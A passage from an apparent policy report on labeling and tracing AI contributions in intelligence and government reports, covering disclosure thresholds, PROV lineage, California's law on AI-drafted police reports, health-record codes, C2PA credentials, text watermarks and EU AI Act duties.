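That reaction helps explain why Hughes and colleagues oppose labeling every use. Sometimes AI's part is so small, such as helping to corroborate a source, that mentioning it would burden a busy reader for no benefit. Details about a tool can also lead decision-makers to give the tool too much weight and neglect other evidence. Because analysts remain responsible for their assessments, they should already have allowed for the tool's errors. One interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if reading it took any skill or interpretation.

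The study contrasts such minor uses with cases where AI was crucial to the conclusion and an error in its output could make the assessment invalid. This suggests asking whether the judgment would still hold if the AI's contribution were wrong. The port forecast would not. The study leaves the exact threshold to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office develops British analytic standards. It recommends that the office write guidance on the threshold and a standard vocabulary for AI's limitations.

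The study's participants mainly objected to technical detail, so the disagreement with Directive 505 is smaller than it first appears. They generally thought that most finished products might need only a statement that AI was used, and many would have accepted a short label.

The researchers note that officials may behave differently when they know they are being observed. They also describe no comparison group that received the same intelligence without any mention of AI, so the exercise cannot show how much of the extra scrutiny the label caused. The invented system was a classifier, and officials who now use chatbots every day might react differently. Hughes and colleagues expected the demand for reassurance to fall as AI became familiar. Their study also excluded operational and tactical decisions, such as whether to intercept a ship.

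### One confidence rating

Hughes and colleagues propose to spare readers the technical detail by reducing it in stages. The analyst starts with many measures, such as error rates, precision, recall, the origin of the training data and the source of the model. The analyst reduces these to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then combines them into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps determine the wording of the final report, where British analysts use a standard scale to express likelihood and a standard way of stating confidence.

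This fits the British system, in which ministers do not see separate scores for each human source either. A minister can use "moderate confidence" more easily than a table of error rates.

An average score can hide how well a model performs in a crisis, though. Suppose one model is right in 80 percent of forecasts in both quiet periods and crises, while another is right in 95 percent in quiet periods and 65 percent in crises. If the test cases are split evenly between quiet periods and crises, both models average 80 percent. A ministry asking about a port in crisis should much prefer the first model. The separate score for consistency might show the difference, but the final rating could still hide it.

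A rating of the model also doesn't cover the evidence the model received. Even the best model available could have based the port forecast on one agent's notice. The source summary statement therefore has to accompany the rating, and the source record should keep the original measures. The study recommends a layered report, with simple text for everyone and technical annexes on request, which would allow this.

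### The case for always labeling

When analysts only have to disclose AI use above a threshold, readers cannot tell what a missing label means. It might mean that nobody used AI, that the analyst considered its part too small to mention, or that the analyst forgot. The analyst also decides whether the threshold applies, and may have a reason not to disclose AI use if readers trust disclosed AI work less.

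A threshold for recording AI use would probably have exempted the West Midlands report, because the sentence about the West Ham match was a minor detail and the case against the Maccabi fans did not depend on it. Yet when MPs asked the chief constable about AI, the force badly needed to know where that sentence came from. The inspectorate later called for safety advisory groups to declare AI use, with no exception for minor uses. A complete record also lets an organization find every report that used a tool if the tool turns out to be faulty.

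However, readers learn less from labels when everything has one. Suppose AI contributes to 80 of a ministry's 100 monthly reports but makes the main judgment in only eight. If all 80 carry the same "AI-assisted" label, AI made the main judgment in only one labeled report in ten, and readers will soon stop noticing the label.

An office can address the main arguments for and against full disclosure by recording every use of AI but prominently labeling only those that could change the conclusion. This keeps the record complete without distracting readers with minor uses. An office could apply this to the port report as follows.

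| What AI did | What readers see | What the source record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling | Nothing beyond a standard line about AI use | The tool's name |
| Translated a shipping report | A note in that report's endnote | The original text and any check of the translation |
| Chose six reports out of 40 | A sentence in the source summary statement | The full list and the prompt |
| Drafted text from the analyst's notes | The standard line, if the meaning did not change | The notes and the first draft |
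| Judged that the port is likely to close | A label in the sentence and the two-line descriptor | Everything in the port record |

The drafting row is the hardest to apply, because AI can turn "could disrupt the port" in the analyst's notes into "is likely to close the port". The analyst can compare the draft with the notes and give the stronger label to any sentence where the likelihood, scope or cause has changed. If the analyst kept no notes, the office should treat the draft as a judgment by default.

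The table also combines labels on the document with labels on individual claims. A document label takes little effort to add and gives every reader some notice, which is roughly what Directive 505 requires, but readers can't use it to identify which of 30 statements came from a model. Directive 206 already requires sourcing for individual claims, with a separate endnote for each judgment that depends on a source.

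Labeling individual claims may also lead readers to assume that a person checked every unlabeled sentence. Most of the errors Cooke found in the West Midlands report were in sentences that nobody has linked to AI. Limiting these labels to judgments, while the standard line covers the whole document, reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

The labelled port forecast might read: "A language model that read 40 shipping reports judged, mainly from one shipping agent's notice, that the port is likely to close by 3 April." The ministry's style guide should prohibit shortening this to "The port is likely to close by 3 April".

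## Keeping the record attached through edits, summaries and briefings

The trade ministry can forbid its own staff from shortening the port forecast to "The port is likely to close by 3 April", but it has no authority over an adviser in the transport ministry or a summarizing tool in the prime minister's office. Few people who handle the forecast later will open the file that holds its source record. The sentence itself therefore needs a few words about where the judgment came from and a reference to that record, here called P-17.

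| Version | Label lost | Label kept |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's paragraph | "The port is likely to close to commercial ships by 3 April. Tug crews will stop work over unpaid wages." | "A language model that read 40 shipping reports judged, mainly from one shipping agent's notice, that the port is likely to close to commercial ships by 3 April (P-17)." |
| One-page summary | "The port will probably close within weeks." | "The port is likely to close to commercial ships by 3 April (AI judgment, mainly one source; P-17)." |
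| Spoken sentence | "Minister, we expect the port to close." | "An AI forecast, based mostly on one shipping agent, is that the port will probably close to commercial ships by 3 April." |

The label in the middle column disappears at the first step. The date becomes "within weeks" and then disappears too, and the agent's claim about the tug crews is restated as fact. The label in the right-hand column shrinks from 16 words to five between the paragraph and the summary. It no longer mentions the 40 reports, but a reader can recover that detail through P-17. The minister can still see from the label that a machine made the judgment and that the evidence is thin.

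### Forwarding and quoting

Forwarding the whole report is the safest way to share it, because the label, endnotes and reference all go with it. But many recipients will read only the line in the covering email, such as "Port to close by April, see attached", so the sender should either add the short label to that line or leave out the conclusion. Anyone who copies a single passage should check that the label and reference are copied with it.

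If the transport ministry uses the forecast, its endnote could cite the trade ministry's report, but a reader would then have to find that report to learn about the model. Under ODNI's Directive 206, analysts should cite the most original source, so the endnote should give P-17. The directive adds that the source should present the information in a form suitable for analysis, so if P-17 contains only a raw chat log, the transport ministry can cite the trade ministry's report and copy its source descriptor.

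The transport ministry should also explain any substantial change to the descriptor, as Directive 206 requires of US analysts. Suppose a transport analyst phones the shipping agent on 9 March and hears that the tug crews' employer has offered to pay them. The descriptor should mention the offer and give the call as the reason for the change.

Phone calls are now sources too, and the directive's retention rule covers them along with briefings and chat sessions. Under such a rule, West Midlands Police would have had to keep a record of its call with the Dutch commanders.

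### Merging reports that share an origin

An official in the prime minister's office now has two reports forecasting a closure, one from the trade ministry and one from the transport ministry. Before writing that two ministries agree, the official needs the data lineage of each forecast, the chain of documents and processing steps behind it.

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such chains. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its main terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document, a dataset or an idea. An activity, such as a model run, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organization or running software.

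*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. Using the provenance record, the blogger can trace the chart back to the step that drew it, then to the step that grouped the figures by region, and finally to a government dataset. The record also names the chart company employee who carried out both steps. The newspaper, the company and the government agency each put their own prefix on the items they describe, so a reader can combine their records without confusing items that share a name. Ministries could also use prefixes, as in "trade:P-17".

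The graph below shows the port forecast in PROV's terms. The arrows run from later things to earlier ones, as they do in PROV diagrams.

```
 Trade ministry report      Transport ministry report
           \                       /
    was derived from        was derived from
             \                   /
              v                 v
              The model's answer
                      |
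               was generated by
                      v
             Model run on 3 March
                      |
                     used
                      v
              40 shipping reports
                      |
         12 of them were derived from
                      v
         The shipping agent's notice
```

The two lines meet at the model's answer, so the official should count the forecasts as one. If the transport ministry had instead run a different model on its own set of reports, the lines might meet only at their original source, the agent's notice. The two forecasts would have separate reasoning but still depend on the same agent, so the official has to trace both lines back to the source.

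The word "used" in the graph is deliberately weaker than "was derived from". Moreau and Missier point out that a painting does not derive from paint that the painter mixed but never put on the canvas. A log can prove that the run used all 40 reports, but not which of them shaped the answer. The model cited six, one of which concerned the wrong port. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides what counts as derivation, so the record should name that person.

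PROV is also too general to settle how an office should record its work with a chatbot. *LLMography* (2026) notes that general provenance models do not specify how to represent prompts, corrections, rejected alternatives or human validation, and proposes an extension for them. For example, one office could record a prompt as an input to the run, while another could record it as a plan, PROV's term for a set of steps that someone intends to follow. The two offices would then find it harder to combine their records.

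A graph contains only the links somebody recorded. If the transport analyst pasted the forecast without its reference, the graph would show two unconnected reports that appear to corroborate each other. The official should treat a missing link as unknown and ask both authors what sources they worked from. Two or three reports don't require special software, and a line in the merged report is enough: "Both forecasts come from one model run (P-17)."

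### Removing sensitive detail

Suppose the trade ministry wants to warn shipping companies without revealing which agent's notices it reads. Under Directive 206, a sanitized copy (one without the sensitive detail) should still contain sourcing information, although analysts may modify it or, if necessary, remove it. They can leave out parts of an endnote as long as a reader with the right access can still find the source. They can even keep only a standard identifier, because the identifiers are unclassified. P-17 could serve the same purpose if the number reveals nothing sensitive.

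*Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 208) says that the facts, judgments, confidence levels and expressions of probability in a sanitized version must be consistent with those in the original. The ministry can therefore change "one shipping agent" to "one commercial source", but it should not write "commercial sources", which implies more than one. It also cannot weaken "likely" to "possible" to make the shorter text less blunt.

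Some intelligence reports include a tearline, a marked line below which the text is safe to share more widely. Under Directive 206, the endnotes go above that line, so someone who receives only the text below it may get none of them. Putting the provenance label in the sentence itself avoids this problem.

Keeping the record attached to public versions is harder, because the directive requires agencies to remove sourcing information before they publish. This protects spies, but it can also create circular reporting. A newspaper could report the published forecast, and an analyst in another ministry could then cite the newspaper as a public source supporting the original. Unless the use of AI is itself secret, the published text should at least keep the words "AI forecast". Directive 206 also has agencies keep the full product together with its sanitized and tearline versions, so a checker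 who suspects circular reporting can compare the newspaper's wording with them.

### Briefing aloud, and sending the forecast outside

In a briefing, the adviser should give the source before the claim, which makes the sleeper effect less likely. "An AI forecast, based mostly on one shipping agent" takes about four seconds to say. The note-taker should write those words in the minutes, because the minutes may be the only version other officials see.

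When the ministry sends the forecast to another organization, the recipient may have no access to the ministry's files and so no way to look up P-17. The ministry should include the full descriptor in the text, attach whatever parts of the record it can share, and name an office that will answer questions. It should also ask the recipient to keep the reference in anything that quotes the forecast. The ministry cannot enforce this, but the request is easy to make, and if the reference is kept, the ministry can identify its own forecast when it appears in someone else's report.

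When an urgent report has to go out before its endnotes are complete, Directive 206 requires the agency to reissue it with all its sources as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. That limit is far too long for the port. A forecast issued on 3 March could go without its sources until 2 April, the day before the port is supposed to have closed. A ministry that borrows the rule should require the sources before the minister decides whether to divert ships. The five-word label should go out with the first version, since it takes no research to write.

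### When a second AI system writes the summary

Suppose the prime minister's office gives its own language model the trade ministry's report and 11 others and asks for a one-page summary. The office should give the model each claim with its source, certainty and reference on separate lines. This format did better in Kwon's tests, but it is not enough on its own, because many qualifications still disappeared.

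Keeping the label away from the model is safer, because the model then can't drop it. Software can split the reports into items, have the model shorten each one, and then copy the label from the source record onto the shortened version. This method fails if the model merges two items into one sentence, so the software should then attach both labels and send the sentence to a person. Someone also has to compare the likelihood words with the original, because the model can still change "possible" to "likely" while the label stays in place.

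An automatic count of references catches some of the remaining losses. If the page mentions the port but omits P-17, the software can hold the page until someone looks at it. Where possible, the second model should also work from the original report rather than another office's summary, so distortions do not build up.

The second run needs its own entry in the record, with the model, version, prompt and the exact text it received. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to represent AI agents in workflows, because earlier extensions for agents predate such systems and lack some of the concepts needed to represent them. Readers of the one-page summary need only a line at the foot saying that AI summarized the page, as long as the port forecast keeps its own label. Without that label, they would assume that a person made the forecast and AI merely shortened it.

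Provenance systems usually store traces for people to search afterwards. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) proposes a system that uses the lineage as it runs to decide which steps to repeat and which results are no longer valid. If the shipping agent withdrew the notice, such a system could mark both the forecast and the one-page summary as out of date.

### California's law on AI-written police reports

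California has put several of these ideas into law for police reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Penal Code section 13663*.

Police agencies must have a policy requiring any report written wholly or partly with AI to name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and it must maintain an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings went into the report.

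The disclosure can appear on every page or in the body of the text. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill that allowed only disclosure on every page. A line in the body is more likely than a page footer to survive when someone copies the narrative into another system, and staff can search for it to find every AI-written report.

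The rule about first drafts conflicted with the design of Draft One, a widely used product from the police body camera maker Axon. Draft One turns recorded audio into a narrative for the officer to edit. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not save its original draft. Once the officer had pasted the text into the police report and closed the window, the officer's memory was the only way to tell which words the AI had written.

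Axon had made this choice deliberately. In remarks quoted by EFF, an Axon product manager said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices, or to have extra copies "floating around". EFF answered that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could claim that the AI wrote the contradictory part, and nobody could easily disprove it. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, while associations of police chiefs and officers opposed it. The bill's author argued that products already offered the required features, but listed only the footer, the program's name, the audit trail and the saved recordings, not the first draft.

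After Newsom signed the bill, EFF wrote that either Axon would have to change Draft One, officers would have to save the drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, dated 18 May 2026, has a section called "Original AI-generated draft retention report", which suggests that the company has since added a way to keep drafts.

The guide also shows that a saved draft can leave gaps. Before Draft One writes anything, an officer can speak or type additional details, and can even create a narrative from those details without any recording. The audit trail shows that the officer added something, but the system does not keep the words. If a claim in the draft is not in the recording, a defense lawyer therefore cannot tell from these records whether the officer supplied it or the AI made it up. California's law does not close this gap, because it requires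 the audit trail to identify only the person and the footage.

Comparing the first draft with the final report also doesn't show whether the officer carefully checked the unchanged sentences or never read them. It shows only what the officer changed.

The law is also narrow, applying only to AI that drafts a narrative from body-camera or in-car recordings or improves a report that an officer has dictated. It would probably not cover a sentence that an officer found through a chatbot search and typed in, which is roughly what seems to have happened in Birmingham.

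### Labels in health records

The committee's analysis of the bill recounts a doctor's testimony about an AI system that wrote up a consultation with an HIV-positive patient. The patient mentioned pine needles in the yard, and the system described the patient as an intravenous drug user. If such a mistake stays in the record, later doctors may read it as something a colleague learned from the patient.

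HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health data, is working on a way to mark such entries. Its draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, is for systems that use FHIR, HL7's format for passing records between hospitals, laboratories and other users. Any item that AI has influenced must carry the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The code is always in the same place in the item's metadata, so software can find it without knowing whether the item is a blood test or a care plan. A label can also mark just one part of an item, such as a conclusion that AI added to a laboratory result.

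A second, optional layer can record the model, the prompt, the patient data the system received and the people who reviewed the output. HL7 warns that receiving systems should not treat the absence of this layer as evidence that no AI was involved. The same caution applies to a ministry, where a missing source record may only mean that nobody wrote one.

The AIAST code doesn't show how much the AI did or whether a clinician checked it, so a corrected spelling and a suggested diagnosis can carry the same code. A ministry that designs its own codes could have separate ones for finding sources, summarizing, drafting and judging, which would give readers more information in the same space.

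Health systems can keep this record attached more easily than ministries can, because they exchange much of their information as structured items with room for a code, while most briefings are plain text. But a doctor who copies a sentence from a tagged record into a letter will probably leave the tag behind, so the wording itself still needs to show the origin.

### What the labels cost

The most visible drawback of labeling claims is clutter. Suppose a one-page summary has 400 words and makes ten claims. A five-word label and a one-word reference on each claim would add 60 words, or 15 percent. If only two of the claims depend on an AI judgment, labeling only those two would add 12 words, or 3 percent.

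The extra work varies more, from seconds to copy a label to perhaps an hour of phone calls to trace two reports to a common origin. This matters most where AI saves little time. The California committee cites a randomized trial, the only one it knew of, that found no measurable difference in the time officers spent on reports. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, likewise say that studies have found no time savings, and that errors can get through even when officers review the drafts. An office should count record-keeping as part of the work of using the tool, and reserve the slow tracing for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

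Readers may also stop noticing the labels. California's sentence carries this risk because it is the same whether AI wrote one clause or the entire report. Axon's guide describes settings that police agencies can switch on to keep officers attentive. Draft One can insert obvious errors that the officer must remove before submitting the report, or require a minimum amount of editing. These measures test the officer who signs the report, not its later readers, and an officer can meet the editing minimum with trivial wording changes. A label such as "mainly one source" may hold readers' attention longer than a fixed sentence, because it varies with the evidence and gives them something to ask about, but an office would have to test this on its own readers.

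A label can also get a document rejected. EFF reports that the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, refuses any police narrative produced with the help of AI. This rule protects the court from unreliable drafts, but it also gives officers a strong reason to leave the label off.

### A short label above, the full record on request

Most of these burdens shrink if each reader gets only as much of the record as they need. The minister sees "AI judgment, mainly one source; P-17" in the sentence. An adviser who wants more detail can read the two-line descriptor in the trade ministry's report. An official who doubts the forecast can ask for the full record, with the prompt and the 40 reports.

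HL7's guide has the same structure, with a compulsory code and optional detail behind it. Directive 206 similarly calls for enough sourcing to let readers judge the quality of the evidence while "avoiding exhaustive source listings". It also calls for a system that would give authorized readers access to the cited material without adding text to the page.

The short label has to make sense by itself, because most readers will never ask for anything else. "See P-17" is meaningless without the record, and "AI-assisted" doesn't show that the model made the judgment. The full record is useful only if someone can produce it in time. A minister who has to decide by noon whether to divert a ship cannot wait two days for an archive request. Each record should therefore name a person who can open it and a deputy.

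## What content credentials and watermarks can do for text

The port forecast keeps its label only if people copy a few extra words every time they reuse it. Software could do some of this for them by putting a signed content credential in the file or a watermark in the wording. Most work on credentials has focused on pictures and video. Credentials are harder to use for office text because people constantly copy it out of its original file.

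### How software builds a content credential

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the standard for content credentials. In February, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard.

Suppose the trade ministry's chat tool supported the standard. When it saved the model's answer as a PDF on 3 March, it would build the credential like this:

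1. The tool writes assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA's implementation guidance requires at least one that describes whether someone created the file from scratch or opened it for editing. A field in that statement can identify the content as the output of generative AI. The ministry could add statements of its own, such as the reference P-17.
2. The tool runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. If anyone later changes "likely" to "possible", the function gives a different string. The tool stores the original string in the credential, which therefore matches only this version of the file.
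3. The tool lists the assertions in a claim and signs it with a private key. Checking software, called a validator, uses the matching public key to confirm that the claim is unchanged. It also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list.
4. When the analyst builds a report from the answer in another supporting program, that program issues a new credential. It lists the answer as an "ingredient" and includes the answer's own credential. The 40 shipping reports can be ingredients of the answer in the same way.

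The ingredients link each file to its sources, as the PROV graph does, but with signatures. A credential usually includes an ingredient's history without the ingredient itself, so a later reader who doesn't have the shipping agent's notice cannot recompute its hash. The software checks each ingredient when adding it and records the result. The ministry therefore still has to keep copies of all 40 reports.

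A credential can also describe changes to part of a document. Version 2.3 of the specification, published in January (C2PA, 2026), gives example entries for pages deleted from a PDF and for a redaction under a freedom-of-information request. In a PDF, a credential can also apply to a single picture or piece of content. In principle, the ministry could use this to mark the one sentence that a model wrote. The minister would see the mark only in software that displays credentials for individual pieces of content.

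### What a valid signature proves

If the validator accepts the port report, the reader knows that the holder of a particular key signed these statements, and that neither the statements nor the protected parts of the file have changed since. This doesn't make the forecast more reliable, because it still depends mainly on one agent's notice. C2PA acknowledges that provenance information "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". West Midlands Police could have issued its report with a valid credential, and the report would still have cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened.

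The signed statements can also be incomplete. If the analyst reads the forecast in a free chatbot and types it into a word processor that supports credentials, the credential will correctly record a new document. It will not mention AI, because the word processor cannot detect that the text came from a chatbot.

C2PA describes a similar gap for pictures, which occurs when someone crops a photograph in a program that does not support credentials and then opens it in one that does. No record describes the crop, but whoever signs the next credential implicitly vouches for it. In the ministry, whoever signed the final report would also implicitly vouch for every change a section head had made in an ordinary editor.

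The way software displays the result could also mislead readers. C2PA expects programs to show a badge or icon indicating that the file and its provenance are authentic and intact. A busy minister could easily take "authentic" to mean "reliable". A missing badge is also hard to interpret. C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without credentials, because adding them is optional.

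### Tests of the standard

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what the researchers call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. They examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 and concluded that nobody should yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. One of the researchers works at the US National Security Agency.

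Some of the findings would matter even to an office that only wanted honest records. C2PA-certified validators sometimes disagreed about the same image. In one case, a photographer got a camera to sign an AI-generated picture, and the manufacturer revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, to protect users' privacy.

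Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The specification is meant to prevent this by letting validators check a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted timestamp. A ministry that keeps its forecasts for five years should not count on that, and should save the validator's result with each file on the day of issue.

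According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

All four worked examples are images. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on the state of the field, defines media as "images, audio, or video", which excludes text. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of Word files or PDFs passing through an ordinary office's email and document systems. The evidence from images suggests that a ministry should run its own test before depending on credentials.

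### Credentials in documents

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, covers PDFs and the usual office document formats. A modern Word file is a ZIP archive of smaller files that hold the text, pictures and styles. The software hashes every file in the archive and the archive's index, then adds the credential as another file.

This detects any change, so correcting a comma breaks the match just as reversing the forecast does, and the match stays broken until a supporting program issues a new credential. When someone saves the document, an ordinary word processor may also rebuild the bundle without the credential. Offices that already use Word's built-in digital signatures must apply them before adding the credential.

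Credentials therefore suit documents that nobody should edit again. The ministry could attach one to the final PDF of the port report, and anyone who received the file could check that it was the version the ministry issued.

### Credentials in plain text

A plain text message has no separate place to store data about itself, so version 2.3 stores the credential in invisible characters within the text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 "variation selectors". These normally select between versions of the character before them, such as the plain and emoji forms of a symbol. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can turn a credential into a string of variation selectors, one for each byte, and place it at the end of the text. Someone who copies the whole text also copies the credential.

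Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes these characters as persisting through copy and paste. Encypher wrote this part of the specification and sells services based on it. The method should work as described, but only if every program that handles the text preserves the characters. A 5,000-byte credential adds about 5,000 invisible characters to a paragraph that may have only 600 visible ones. A web form with a 4,000-character limit will cut off or reject the text, and the person pasting it will not see why.

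The credential sits at the end of the text, so a colleague who copies only the second of three paragraphs leaves it behind. Copying only the last paragraph includes the credential, but the check fails because the hash covers all three paragraphs. The check also fails if someone pastes the entire text into a longer draft. In both of these cases, a validator may still find the credential, but it cannot confirm that the credential belongs to the text around it.

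Specialists who maintain Unicode object that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard's rules (Constable and Hadley, 2026, *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*). In January, the Unicode Consortium's technical committee discussed the method's fragility and security and recommended setting up a formal liaison with C2PA.

In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that programs show misplaced characters of this kind as the missing-character symbol, usually a small box. They are concerned that hidden characters can deceive readers or pass unseen instructions to an AI system. Under that rule, the port paragraph could end in about 5,000 boxes. An office that strips hidden characters from incoming mail for the same security reasons would also strip the credentials.

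Text with some structure has better places for a credential. Version 2.4 has one method for web pages and another for text such as source code, where a marked block in a comment holds the credential or a link to it. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software developer's guide, the specification reserves the invisible method for cases where no other method is feasible. For a ministry, those would mostly be chat messages and plain emails, where a short label in words is simpler.

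### How a text watermark works

A watermark needs no extra characters because it is embedded in the choice of words. The best-known early method is the green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) still uses it as its example.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a score. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the preceding text and a secret key to put part of the vocabulary, say half, on a green list, and slightly raises the scores of those tokens. The model can still pick a token outside the list when no other fits, as in a date or the name of a ship. When several words would do equally well, it picks a green one more often than by chance.

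Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Treating each word as one token, the test is

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

T is the number of words, g is the number of green ones, and p is the share that would be green by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green words over the number expected by chance. The denominator is how much the green count typically varies in text with no watermark. If 140 of 200 words are green and p is 0.5, the surplus is 40 and the typical variation is about 7.1, so z is 5.7.

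| Text | Words | Green words | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 200 | 140 | 100 | 5.7 |
| The answer after a rewrite that keeps a quarter of the words | 200 | 110 | 100 | 1.4 |
| A 40-word extract from the answer | 40 | 28 | 20 | 2.5 |

In the rewritten version, 35 of the 50 surviving words are green, and about 75 of the analyst's own 150 words are green by chance. Even this estimate is generous. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that the green list in the original method changes with the preceding words, so a surviving word may no longer count as green if the analyst changed the word before it. Detection needs a long enough passage that stays close to what the model wrote.

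The extract has the same share of green words as the full answer, but it is too short for that share to be strong evidence of a watermark. Similarly, 140 heads in 200 coin tosses would suggest a biased coin, but seven in ten is unremarkable.

With a detection threshold near 4, software would miss both the rewrite and the extract. Lowering the threshold would catch them, but it would also lead to accusations against people who had not used AI. Suppose an office tests 10,000 paragraphs that people wrote themselves. The formula predicts less than one false alarm at a threshold of 4, about 60 at 2.5, and about 800 at 1.4. The real numbers are likely to be higher. The formula is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that it produces more false positives than expected.

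By the same arithmetic, an extract with this strength of watermark needs at least 100 words to reach a z of 4, and a rewritten 200-word answer has to keep about 71 percent of its words. The sentence "The port is likely to close to commercial ships by 3 April" has 12 words, so its z would be only about 3.5 even if every word were green. The watermark therefore cannot identify this forecast when it is quoted alone, although it is the sentence most likely to reach the minister.

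### SynthID-Text

The most prominent text watermark in use is Google's SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it would add the watermark to text from the Gemini app and website. The Decoder reports that SynthID-Text slightly adjusts the model's word probabilities, but only where this would not reduce the quality of the answer. Google also released it as open source, so a ministry that runs its own model could watermark all of its output.

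Google now also appears to watermark text that developers generate through Gemini's programming interface. To test for the watermark, outsiders have to join a waiting list for Google's detection website.

An office can learn very little from a negative watermark check. The author may have used no AI, used a model from another company, rewritten the answer or copied too little of it to detect. A clear positive result is more useful, but it is evidence about where the wording came from, not the judgment. The watermark may be strong when Gemini polishes a forecast that the analyst made alone, yet disappear when Gemini makes the forecast and the analyst rewords it, which a minister has much more reason to want to know about.

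### What survives ordinary office work

The table compares content credentials and watermarks with a label that the analyst writes into the sentence, such as "AI judgment, mainly one source; P-17". The entries are inferred from how each method works, because most have no published tests.

| What someone does | Credential in the file | Watermark | Label in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the whole file | Kept, if the mail system does not alter the file | Kept | Kept |
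| Exports a Word file to PDF | Lost, unless the software supports credentials | Kept | Kept |
| Uploads the file to a system that drops file data | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Pastes one paragraph into an email | Lost | Weaker, because the text is shorter | Kept, if it is in that paragraph |
| Retypes a page word for word | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Rewrites the page | Lost | Mostly lost | Kept only if the writer chooses to keep it |
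| Tells the minister | Lost | Of no use | Kept only if the adviser says it |

A label in the sentence itself does best of the methods listed, but it depends most on people's cooperation. A watermark survives editing by someone who forgets about provenance, as long as they leave most of the wording alone.

C2PA's remedy for lost credentials is to keep a second copy of them in a searchable repository. Software can find that copy using a watermark or a fingerprint, a set of properties computed from the content that also identifies near copies. Inside one ministry, a much simpler method may work. If the chat tool saves every answer, a checker can search them for a suspicious sentence. An exact search would find the 12-word port forecast that a watermark test cannot detect. It would miss a thorough rewrite and would cover only answers from the ministry's own tool.

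The reference P-17 does a similar job in four characters. It also works on paper, where software can't read a credential at all.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. It also requires organizations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

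The disclosure duty has a large exception for text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. But the law firm Reed Smith reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, extended the deadline for the marking obligations to 2 December 2026. There has been almost no time to see how companies mark text in practice.

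The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply with both duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) dates the final version to 10 June 2026, after drafts in December and March, and Reed Smith reports that the code has since been found formally adequate. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code also encourages online platforms to preserve the markings in files that people upload.

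What the marking duty means for plain text is less clear. Constable and Hadley wrote that people who work on Unicode might assume the law refers to structured formats such as PDF, while regulators might expect a mark even in a simple text file. They also wrote that Microsoft, at least, would argue for excluding plain text from enforcement.

Most internal analysis falls outside the disclosure duty, because a report to a minister is not a publication. If the ministry later publishes the report, the exception will often apply, since ministries normally review their reports and take responsibility for them. Deloitte's Australian report contained false references, but if it had been published in the EU, Deloitte could have claimed the exception by pointing to its own review process and its name on the cover.

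The marking duty falls on providers, so it affects internal work indirectly. If an analyst uses a commercial chatbot, the provider should mark the answer, whoever eventually reads it, but the duty does not require the analyst to preserve the mark when pasting a paragraph into a draft. Tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user wrote are exempt. A ministry that builds its own chat tool may count as a provider and have to mark the output itself. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover many of the intelligence agencies' tools.

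### What Chinese law requires

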